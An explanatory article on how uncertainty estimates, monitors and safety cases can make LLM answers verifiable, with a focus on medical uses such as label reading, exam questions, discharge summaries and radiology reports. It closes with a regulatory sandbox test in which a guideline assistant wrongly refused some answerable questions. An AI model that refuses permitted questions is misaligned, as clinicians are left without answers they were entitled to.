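Automated checks also take time. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a security system that sent 31% of its cases to an LLM for a further check. The average decision time rose from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, and the 95th percentile from 0.2 to 22.8 seconds. F1, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 1, improved by only 0.004.

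Human review takes longer, and cases can spend more time waiting than being reviewed. Suppose a reviewer clears an average of 30 cases an hour, and flags arrive at random. By the standard formula for a single queue, the average time from flag to completed review is 12 minutes if 25 cases arrive per hour, and an hour if 29 do. A small increase in false alarms can therefore cause long delays when reviewers are already busy.

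Frequent false alarms may also make reviewers less careful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) describe alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore unfounded warnings, and suggest showing warnings only when error rates are particularly high. Their experiment took participants about ten minutes, too short to show how attention changes over months of use.

A more accurate model can make the problem worse, because a larger share of the monitor's flags will be false alarms. The monitor in the example flags 80% of wrong outputs and about 17% of right ones. If a new model makes only five errors per 1,000 outputs and these rates stay the same, the monitor will catch four errors and raise about 168 false alarms, so only 2.3% of its flags will be real errors. At that rate and a cost ratio of 50 to 1, reviewing the flags is still barely worthwhile in theory, but it would not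 be if the reviewers had stopped paying attention.

### How people respond to displayed uncertainty

Showing the estimate to the user removes the need for a reviewer, but the user has to decide what to do with it. Ideally, users would accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

Early results disagreed on whether a model's expressions of uncertainty change how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used data from a September 2023 experiment in which 404 people answered yes-or-no medical questions, most of them with help from an AI search assistant that was wrong half the time. Without hedges, people who used the assistant answered 64% of the questions correctly. When some of its answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", this rose to 73%. The gain came from questions the assistant got wrong, with no loss on those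 it got right. An impersonal hedge such as "It's unclear, but" had no significant effect on accuracy. People without the assistant did best, at 74%. By contrast, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied heavily on a model's answers whether or not it expressed certainty.

Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer logic questions and estimate the number of beans in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. On logic questions where the advice differed from the person's first answer, highlighting words the model had given a low probability raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 44% to 62%. The share of right advice they followed fell from 66% to 52%, but this drop was not statistically significant.

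A plain reminder to verify the answer did better on the logic questions. People who saw it rejected 56% of the wrong advice and followed 71% of the right advice. The reminder was the same on every answer, so it didn't indicate which ones were doubtful. On the bean task, neither the reminder nor the highlighting significantly improved people's ability to tell good advice from bad.

Villavicencio and colleagues compared three ways of displaying uncertainty with no display. Their 192 participants answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini, which got four of the eight wrong.

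| Display | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| A score for each reasoning step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Highlighted words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting uncertain words increased overall agreement with the model, although a warning should reduce it. Scores for each reasoning step led people to check less: they clicked on a source for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% without scores. The scores came from common methods and were not selected for accuracy, so better estimates might have helped more.

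In the largest of these experiments, the confidence labels had no connection to whether the answer was right. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. People who saw a confidence label rated answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers marked low confidence at 3.62. The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. It was about as large as the difference between people's ratings of right and wrong answers, so a misleading label could cancel out what little they could tell for themselves. A label can therefore help only if the estimate behind it is good.

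Even an accurate label can confuse people. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer. A message such as "I can't read the number before mg" avoids this ambiguity.

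*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested general warnings about the risks of LLMs in an experiment with 500 people seeking health information. The warnings reduced trust but did not make people more confident about when to rely on LLMs.

Users also need a way to resolve the doubt. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which confidence scores made people more likely to follow high-confidence advice but did not improve their decisions. People struggled with the same cases as the AI, so they had no better answers to replace its doubtful ones.

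Sources let users check an answer. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. Sources help only people who can inspect them, and a blind person holding a printed label often cannot.

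## Why is a system without such estimates harder to verify?

The developer of a safety-critical system has to justify its safety to other people, usually with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case consists of top-level claims, an argument that divides them into smaller claims, evidence for these, and the assumptions behind the argument (Adler and Klaes, 2022, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*). For an app that reads medicine labels, the top-level claim might be that no more than one answer in 10,000 gives a wrong dose without a warning.

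This claim is harder to support if nothing marks the doubtful answers, because the system then passes on every wrong answer as if it were right. Let e be the model's error rate and m the share of its errors that a monitor misses:

undetected error rate = e × m

Without a monitor, m is 1, so the undetected error rate equals the model's error rate. The developer can lower it only by improving the model.

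An average from a test set is a poor guide to a single answer, and it also changes with the mix of cases. Suppose a system misreads 1% of printed labels and 40% of handwritten ones. Its error rate is about 3% on a test set where 95% of the labels are printed, but 20.5% in a clinic where half are handwritten. A developer who knew about the two groups could report their error rates separately, but an LLM accepts open-ended input, so nobody can list every kind of question or photograph it will receive or predict how common each will be.

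Silent failures also leave the developer no evidence from use for correcting the safety case. If the app reads 100 mg as 200 mg and nobody notices, the error is logged as an ordinary answer, and the developer may never learn that an error rate of 5% in tests has become 8% in use. A monitor gives staff a short list of outputs to examine. If the safety case assumes that 20% of outputs will be flagged and the share rises to 35%, staff can tell before examining any of them that the model or the cases it handles have probably changed. Safety engineers call such a measurement a safety performance indicator, and *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) discusses its use for AI.

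Staff can still estimate the error rate of a system that lacks uncertainty estimates by checking a random sample of its answers. At a 5% error rate, a sample of 300 would contain about 15 errors, but checking it would not identify users outside the sample who received a wrong dose. A system with a monitor also needs random checks, because the outputs the monitor accepts include the errors it misses.

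### How many tests a claim needs

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough successes to make that chance at most 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A claim of at most one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, the required total rises to about 47,000. Even a system ten times better than the target has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 tests.

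The test cases also have to resemble the cases the system handles in use, and the marking has to be accurate. An automated judge with a 1% error rate would make about 300 mistakes in 30,000 answers, far more than the three failures the target would allow. Human markers who needed two minutes per answer would take 1,000 hours.

One in 10,000 is a demanding target for a learned model. Adler and Klaes compare it with the strictest level in the safety standard IEC 61508, whose target is one failure in 10,000 to one in 100,000 demands. They put the error rates of machine-learning models on common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual precautions. The standard applies its numerical targets only to random hardware faults, so software doesn't have to meet them and they serve only as a comparison.

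### What a monitor changes

A model that is wrong 5% of the time can never meet a target of one in 10,000 alone, however long the developer tests it. With a monitor it can, provided that

m ≤ 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.002

so the monitor may miss at most 0.2% of the model's errors. The monitor in the earlier example of 1,000 outputs missed 20%, which is 100 times too many. These rates are shares of all outputs, including those the monitor blocks. A monitor could meet any such target by blocking everything, so the safety case also has to state how often the system answers.

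Proving that a monitor is this good takes as much testing as before. By the same rule, a miss rate of at most 0.2% requires about 3/0.002 = 1,500 errors, all of them caught. A model that is wrong 5% of the time has to produce about 30,000 outputs to make 1,500 errors. The model's error rate cancels out of the calculation. If t is the target,

errors needed = 3e/t  
outputs needed = (3e/t) / e = 3/t

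The table shows the result for a target of one undetected error in 10,000 outputs.

| Model's error rate | Highest acceptable miss rate | Errors the monitor has to catch without a miss | Ordinary outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 5% | 0.2% | 1,500 | 30,000 |
| 1% | 1% | 300 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 30 | 30,000 |

A better model makes monitoring easier but does not reduce the number of ordinary outputs. The calculation is also slightly optimistic, because it assumes the model's error rate is known, when the developer has to estimate that too.

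The monitor makes the target achievable and lets the developer shorten the tests by collecting errors faster than ordinary use would produce them. The developer could, for example, choose difficult photographs or take errors from trial logs. This works only if the collected errors are representative of those in use. Suppose the developer gets 1,500 errors by blurring photographs, and the monitor catches them all because it detects blur. If 1% of the errors in real use come from sharp photographs and the monitor misses all of those, its miss rate is at least 1%, five times the limit.

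Knowledge of how a checker works can also reduce the amount of testing, as Bloomfield and Rushby explain for conventional software. Suppose engineers have analysed a simple checker and have a prior confidence c that it catches every error of the kind it is for. After it has caught n errors without a miss, the probability that its miss rate is above m is at most

(1 − c)(1 − m)ⁿ / [c + (1 − c)(1 − m)ⁿ]

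With c at 90% and m at 0.2%, this falls below 5% after about 375 errors instead of 1,500. With c at 50%, it takes about 1,470, so weak prior confidence barely reduces the number needed. Engineers might reach 90% confidence in a short program that compares two numbers, but they could not reach it for semantic entropy because it misses errors that a model repeats.

### Why tests cannot reach extreme targets

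Some industries require failure rates far below one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a limit for civil aircraft of one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They point out that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

In the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli worked out what it would take to demonstrate such rates. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so a tester running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be 114 years.

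These times assume a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take only 1.3 years. Many LLM applications are closer to this case, since a patient may ask only a few questions a day and an operator can run many tests in parallel. But 1.3 years at that speed means about 417 million tests, and someone has to decide whether each answer is right. Butler and Finelli warned that checking the answers often takes longer than running the program. For free text, this checking is likely to be the main obstacle.

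Fixing errors as they appear does not solve the problem, because testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find and fixing it improves the system less. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command-and-control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

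Butler and Finelli extrapolated a similar trend for another program. Its failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first bug was removed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

An LLM may have many more rare faults. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) that training cannot remove all harmful outputs because there are "huge numbers of individually rare defects". If 1,000 defects each caused one error in ten million outputs, together they would cause one in 10,000, and repairing one would lower the total by only 0.1%.

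### Uncertainty wrappers

Failure rates of around 1% are easier to demonstrate, and an uncertainty wrapper does so separately for different operating conditions. Michael Kläs and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE, a German software research institute, developed the method. Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022), in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries*, describe a version for detecting pedestrians. It treats the model as a black box and works as follows:

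1. Engineers choose measurable factors that affect accuracy, such as rain, darkness or distance.
2. A program uses labelled cases to build a decision tree, a series of simple questions about these factors that sorts inputs into groups with similar error rates.
3. With new labelled cases, the program calculates an upper bound on the error rate of each group at a chosen confidence level.
4. In use, the wrapper finds the group to which an input belongs and reports that group's bound.
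5. A separate check estimates how likely it is that the input lies outside the conditions for which the developers built the model, for example because a vehicle has left the area where they tested it.

If a group has 299 cases and no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1% at 95% confidence, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 0.05. Two failures in 1,000 cases give a bound of about 0.63%. If there is a 3% chance that the input is out of scope, and the wrapper counts every out-of-scope answer as wrong, the bound for the first group rises to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01, or about 4%.

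In a system that reads labels, the tree might group inputs by whether the text is printed, how sharp the photograph is and how many pixels high the digits are. An auditor can read these criteria and point out a missing one, which is difficult with a probe on thousands of activations. The auditor also gets a bound for each group instead of one average for all cases. Each bound describes a whole group, however, and some inputs in the group may be much riskier than others. If each of 20 groups has a separate 95% bound, up to one of those bounds may be too low on average.

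Another weakness is that the tree's estimate could change abruptly at a boundary, such as when the person in the pedestrian example moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tested five smoother alternatives. Random forests, which average many trees, looked most promising on the Brier score, but all five were harder to interpret and slower to run.

Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, applied wrappers to models that identify blood cell types. For one cell type, a wrapper achieved a Brier score of 0.0028, compared with 0.0047 for always reporting the average error rate. They calculated bounds at 99% confidence and required at least 200 cases per group for that cell type and 50 for the others. At that confidence level, 200 cases without a failure support an upper bound of only 2.3% on the error rate, and 50 cases a bound of 8.8%.

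The 2.3 million calibration measurements came from only 33 healthy donors. Measurements from one person tend to be similar, so they are weaker evidence about new patients than the same number of independent ones. Jöckel and colleagues did not build the scope check, because all their samples came from the intended conditions. A hospital would need one, since not all its patients are healthy.

Both studies used classifiers, whose operating conditions are much easier to describe than those of an assistant that answers any question. For an LLM, a developer could use the wrapper in a narrow application and include a score such as semantic entropy among the factors. The wrapper would then use the groups to convert that score into a bound on the error rate, much as calibration does.

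A developer can update such groups with evidence from use. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, keep a separate record of successes and failures for each combination of conditions, such as rain at night. With two possible outcomes, their usual measure of remaining uncertainty after n observations is

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

A situation that the system has met eight times has an uncertainty of 0.2, compared with 0.002 for one it has met 998 times. In tests on an object detector for road scenes, these records revealed gaps in the data and situations where the detector performed poorly, which a single overall failure rate had not shown. The method can run a model in shadow mode, where the model processes real inputs but its outputs have no effect. For a medicine app, this makes the tests safer but does not lower their cost, because a pharmacist would still have to mark the answers.

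### When the model and the monitor fail together

A monitor is another component that can fail, and its failures may coincide with the model's. Suppose a model is wrong in 5% of cases and a monitor, tested separately, fails in 0.2%. Both fail together in 1 case in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but in 20 in 10,000 if the monitor fails only where the model is wrong. The developer therefore has to measure how often the monitor fails on the cases the model gets wrong.

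Butler and Finelli examined the same problem in systems that run three versions of a program and vote on the output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, and the system runs once a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, the chance of a system failure in an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

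Programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, which Butler and Finelli summarise, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People who work separately can still find the same parts of a problem difficult.

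Tests can reveal a large overlap but cannot rule out a small one that still matters. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and a developer might conclude that the versions were independent. The failure rate calculated on that assumption would be more than 300 times too low.

A monitor for an LLM is likely to share the model's failures. A monitor that samples the same model again cannot detect an error that the model always repeats. One that uses a different LLM may still make the same mistake, as the results on Colombian law showed. A barcode lookup is less likely to share a misreading of the printed text, because it uses different information.

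### Rules, sources and reviewers

The undetected error rate depends on how many errors a check catches, whatever kind of check it is. The verification argument therefore supports checking each output, and an uncertainty estimate is only one way to do so. For some errors, other methods work better and are easier to verify:

- A fixed rule can reject any dose that the manufacturer does not sell. Engineers can examine every line of the rule, but it will not notice 200 mg in place of 100 mg if both strengths exist.
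- Restricted outputs, such as a list of approved medicines or fixed sentences with blanks for the name and strength, prevent invented products and missing warnings. The model can still choose the wrong item.
- A source check can compare every number in an answer with a label or a database. It catches unsupported numbers but not an error in the source, or one made earlier when a program converted the photograph to text.
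- A human reviewer can catch errors that nobody anticipated, but if reviewers miss 10% of them, a model with a 5% error rate still has an undetected error rate of 0.5%. This is 50 times the target of one in 10,000.

An uncertainty estimate is most useful for errors that the rules do not cover. For example, repeated readings of a worn label may alternate between 100 mg and 200 mg, and the rules would accept either because both are valid strengths. If fixed rules miss 30% of errors and the uncertainty estimate misses 20% of those, the combination misses 6%. The 20% has to be measured on errors that passed the rules, because these may be harder to catch than average and a figure measured on all errors could be too optimistic.

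A developer may also be able to avoid using the LLM for the dangerous part of the task. An app could get the medicine's strength from a barcode and use the model only to explain the leaflet. It would then need no uncertainty estimate for a dose read from the photograph, but the explanation would still need a check.

### The dependability view

In a 2025 position paper, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby argue that systems built mainly around an LLM cannot perform dependably, or receive adequate assurance, without external checks. This is a stronger claim than that unmonitored systems are harder to verify. They distinguish using AI safely from trying to make AI itself safe, and consider the second an intractable basis for assurance.

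Bloomfield and Rushby argue that tests are not enough for a critical component, and that engineers also need to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the required properties. Engineers can know this about carefully built conventional software but not about a large neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the network as an untrusted black box and surround it with guards, arranged so that no single failure can cause an accident.

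By this standard, a model's stated confidence is a weak safeguard because it comes from the same model that may be wrong. Token probabilities and probes also depend on that network. An uncertainty wrapper is closer to the recommended approach, especially if it uses information the model does not have, such as a separate measurement of blur.

Many guards need AI as well, because a conventional program cannot easily tell whether a paragraph of medical advice is sound, and a simple sensor cannot recognise every pedestrian. Bloomfield and Rushby accept this and ask that AI-based checkers be "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". Demonstrating this for an opaque checker runs into the same testing arithmetic as before, and their 2024 paper acknowledges that nobody can prove that a guard and a model fail independently. Their approach is therefore strongest where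 conventional software can check the result and weakest for general assistants, where it is hard even to specify a correct answer.

Other engineers rely more on statistical evidence about the AI component itself. Herd and colleagues combine such evidence for selected components with qualitative arguments for the rest of the system. Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that generative AI permits only probabilistic assurance. She would require more confidence when the consequences of failure are more serious and when a person is less likely to notice a problem and step in. A recipe assistant and an app that tells a blind person which tablet to take could therefore need very different evidence, even if they use the same model.

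Littlewood and Strigini had made the related point that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce risk, because human surgeons also make mistakes. The same could be true of a label-reading app if its users would otherwise guess. A safety case could then compare the app with unaided users, which would require data on how often they take the wrong medicine.

### When a change voids the evidence

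Test results apply to the system that was tested, under the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment does not predict its reliability in another. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they see no limit to how much worse this could make the system. They see no way to restore confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

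Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, offer a way to judge whether old evidence still counts. They ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure of its weight is

[P(evidence | claim) − P(evidence | not claim)] / [P(evidence | claim) + P(evidence | not claim)]

The weight is 0.9 if the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, and zero if both are 0.95. Their example is a program that judges test results and that engineers have validated on the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed, the old validation doesn't show how well the program judges results against the new ones, so its weight there is zero.

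The same reasoning applies to a monitor that caught 1,500 errors made by an old model. A new model may make different errors, and the monitor would have passed the old test whether or not it can catch them. The developer needs to test the monitor on errors from the new model or have a good reason to believe the old ones are still representative. A lower average error rate is not such a reason, because the remaining errors may be the hardest to detect.

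Small changes can matter as much as a new model. Shaw describes how a faulty configuration file distributed by the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 caused outages on 8.5 million Windows computers. The company had changed only data since validating its last code release months earlier. For LLMs, the audit of inference settings described earlier showed that changing the sampling temperature alone can break a conformal guarantee. A new prompt, a different document collection, an updated camera or a new group of users can also invalidate a measured miss rate.

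Some evidence remains valid when the model changes. If conventional software blocks every dose that is absent from a database, the app will show no such dose whichever model it uses, as long as the software and the database stay the same. The share of all errors that this rule catches can still change, because it depends on which errors the new model makes. An operator who rents a model should therefore stay on one version where the provider allows it, record every setting and repeat the relevant tests before switching. At a target of one undetected error in 10,000, repeating the tests in full requires another 30,000 marked outputs, unless the operator can gather representative errors faster.

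## What has been found in healthcare?

Uncertainty estimates in healthcare are easiest to test on medical exam questions, because these have agreed answers. There is less evidence from clinical notes, radiology reports and working products, but it matters more because real cases do not come with a list of possible answers.

### Confidence in answers to medical questions

In tests of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Llama 3 on open-ended patient scenarios, agreement among 15 sampled answers generally predicted correctness better than token probabilities or stated confidence did. The best agreement score for each model had an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.79 for diagnoses, but only 0.56 to 0.75 for treatment choices. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured agreement between samples for the later models o1, Gemini-pro, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1,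 and found that all four were also overconfident.

Stated confidence has improved since those early tests. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,000 medical-school questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 100 in a second call. The table shows averages over the specialties.

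| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Averaged across models, ECE ranged from 0.041 for questions about skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. With 100 questions, a perfectly calibrated model that is right 90% of the time would show an ECE of about 0.02 or more by chance, so chance can explain some of this spread but hardly all. A hospital that checked calibration only on questions pooled across specialties could miss a specialty in which the model is far too confident.

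Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. They compared it with Jev, a system from TypeSafe AI that assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options without generating text. The tests included three large sets of questions:

- MetaMedQA, exam questions of which some cannot be answered
- PubMedQA, research questions to answer from a paper's abstract
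- DiagnosisArena-MCQ, difficult published cases with four possible diagnoses

GPT-6 Sol stated a probability for every option. The last two columns of the table cover answers with a probability of at least 0.9.

| Questions and model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Share of answers at 0.9 or above | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 0.146 | 0.801 | 93.2% | 85.9% |
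| MetaMedQA, Jev | 74.8% | 0.063 | 0.845 | 52.9% | 93.4% |
| PubMedQA, GPT-6 Sol | 78.2% | 0.141 | 0.732 | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| PubMedQA, Jev | 78.4% | 0.141 | 0.766 | 76.8% | 87.8% |
| DiagnosisArena, GPT-6 Sol | 82.4% | 0.084 | 0.768 | 71.1% | 91.1% |
| DiagnosisArena, Jev | 59.8% | 0.105 | 0.645 | 17.3% | 75.9% |

Accepting only answers with a probability of at least 0.9 lowered GPT-6 Sol's error rate on MetaMedQA only from 17.3% to 14.1%, because the model gave nearly every answer a probability that high, including 180 of its 237 wrong ones. A stricter threshold worked much better. When the model answered only the 53% of questions it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.2%. Its probabilities are therefore useful for ranking answers, but not as estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct, so an operator would have to use labelled cases to find the right threshold.

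On MetaMedQA, Jev's probabilities were much better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol's, but Jev was no more accurate when the two models answered a similar share of the questions. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the model made up for this by making fewer mistakes to begin with. On the difficult cases, Jev's confidence separated them so poorly that even its most confident answers were wrong about one time in four.

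### Questions with no right answer

Maxime Griot and colleagues published MetaMedQA in *Nature Communications* in 2025 to test whether models recognise the limits of their knowledge. Each of its 1,373 questions has four ordinary options plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "None of the above" is correct for 115 questions and "I don't know" for 162, including 100 about an organ that does not exist.

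GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly. It chose "None of the above" on 73.9% of the questions where that was the correct answer, but chose "I don't know" on only 8.6% of the questions where it should have. These rates imply that 148 of its 237 errors were on questions where it should have chosen "I don't know". This helps explain why its ECE of 0.146 is much worse than GPT-5's 0.063 on ordinary exam questions, although the prompts also differed.

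How often a model answers "I don't know" depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. According to Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, GPT-4o chose "I don't know" for 3.7% of these questions with Griot's basic prompt and for 44% to 52% when the prompt warned that some questions might be unanswerable. GPT-6 Sol received no warning. In *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), GPT-5.5 also had to judge whether it needed more information. It recognised 56.2% of the unanswerable questions, and its ECE was 0.062.

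GPT-5.5's overall accuracy was 84.9%, compared with 82.7% for GPT-6 Sol. GPT-5.5's published rates imply that it got only about 91% of the ordinary questions right, so its advantage came entirely from declining more often. The request to judge the information may have led it to decline more, but comparing the two studies does not separate the prompt's effect from the model's.

Newer models are clearly better than older ones at detecting that the correct option is missing. GPT-5.5 detected this in 67.8% of the relevant questions, compared with 19.1% for GPT-4.1-nano, a small model from 2025. Without a warning, however, GPT-6 Sol was only slightly more likely than GPT-4o to answer that it did not know.

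In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of the option to abstain. They took difficult cases published by the medical journal *JAMA* and replaced the right diagnosis with one of three phrases, leaving three wrong diagnoses. GPT-5.2 chose to abstain in just over half the cases when the phrase was "None of the above", in 25% when it was "I don't know" and in 20% when it was "I need assistance". Otherwise it picked a wrong diagnosis. The phrases differ slightly in meaning, since a model can reject all the diagnoses without being unsure, but choosing any of them protects a patient equally well from a wrong diagnosis.

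Guo and colleagues also compared how often each of 17 models chose the right answer when it was among the options with how often the model abstained when the right answer was absent. The gap between these two rates was generally wider in larger models. Adding "I don't know" to the options made some models choose wrong answers more often, so a developer who adds this option to a triage form needs to test whether it helps.

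In real cases, a missing fact is more common than a missing correct option. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to find and delete details that each exam question depended on, then measured uncertainty by the size of the conformal prediction set. Deleting the details raised uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. Part of that difference may arise simply because an extra option gives the set one more possible member. The small effect of the deletions is still worrying, because a doctor cannot use an estimate to notice that a crucial fact is missing if the estimate barely changes when the fact is removed. Larger models and advanced prompts brought little improvement.

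### Clinical notes and discharge summaries

A discharge summary tells a patient what happened in hospital and what to do next. One wrong word can matter, so Xiao, Soni and Wang (2026), in *Reverse Probing*, scored individual tokens in existing summaries. Their program runs each summary through a model twice, once with the hospital record and once without, and compares the probabilities:

support = ln P(token | record, summary so far) − ln P(token | summary so far)

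If the record raises the probability of a medicine's name from 0.02 to 0.80, the name's support is ln 40, or about 3.7. If the probability is 0.30 with or without the record, the support is zero, and the name may just be common in such sentences. A classifier combines this measure with hundreds of others from the model's activations, attention and output probabilities.

Two medical experts had marked the unsupported passages in 100 summaries written by doctors and 100 written by LLMs. On two biomedical models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the method had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94. Eight general methods adapted to the task, including semantic entropy and its probes, scored 0.41 to 0.72. The adaptations put some of them at a disadvantage. For example, the researchers applied semantic entropy by asking the model to explain each sentence ten times, which semantic entropy was not designed for.

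Even a good AUROC leaves many false alarms when errors are rare. Only about 2% of the tokens in the LLM-written summaries were unsupported, and the area under the precision-recall curve on these summaries was at most 0.29. That area is roughly the average share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, so a reviewer would mostly see false alarms.

The doctors' summaries contained an average of 2.9 unsupported passages, compared with 1.1 in the LLMs' summaries. An unsupported statement is not necessarily false, because a doctor may have known something that the record left out. Reviewers can use the method to find statements to check, but they need another source to decide whether those statements are true.

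Notes can also leave the diagnosis uncertain. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* tested whether models recognise this uncertainty in MIMIC, a large public collection of hospital records. The best off-the-shelf model had an accuracy of 5.7%, and fine-tuning raised accuracy to between 59% and 66%. Models can evidently learn the skill, but both of these studies used records from a single hospital in Boston, so they do not establish that the skill transfers to another hospital's notes.

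### Radiology reports

Models that write radiology reports differ widely in how often they invent findings. *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* found hallucinations in 5.4% of MedGemma's reports on emergency chest X-rays, 11.0% of Lingshu's, 12.3% of MedVersa's and 17.4% of MAIRA-2's. The rate was 0.3% for AIRead, a specialised system, and 0.1% for radiologists. These error rates were measured at design time and do not estimate how likely an individual report is to contain a hallucination.

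A monitor that checked only for hallucinated findings would miss most of the serious faults in AIRead's reports. In cases that trainee radiologists had read, reviewers had clinically significant disagreements with 5.6% of AIRead's reports and 13.3% of the trainees' reports.

Researchers are adapting runtime uncertainty estimates to images. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied the counting version of semantic entropy to models that interpret radiology images. *UR$^{2}$-MLLM* (2026) describes a model trained on phrases such as "cannot exclude" in radiologists' reports, each linked to a region of the image, so that the model learns to mark doubtful regions. Such a model learns where radiologists tend to hedge, but it may make mistakes elsewhere, for example in a region that radiologists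 find easy to read.

### SmartGuideline

SmartGuideline, from the company AutoMedica, answers clinicians' questions about treatment guidelines. It retrieves passages from the guidelines of England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) and from the British National Formulary, a reference book on medicines. It then writes an answer with citations. If it finds no relevant passage, it abstains from answering, but it does not base this decision on a numerical uncertainty score.

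The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) studied it in the AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI medical devices under supervision. *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* presents the first results, which experts discussed at a workshop on 28 February 2025. People reviewed every answer and counted a hallucination as major if it could plausibly mislead a clinical decision. The programme's main report, *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*, followed in October 2025 with results from a later version.

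| Test | System | Answers | Hallucinations | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | SmartGuideline | 333 | 0 | 35 (10.5%) |
| First version | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 major (7.5%) | 0 |
| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

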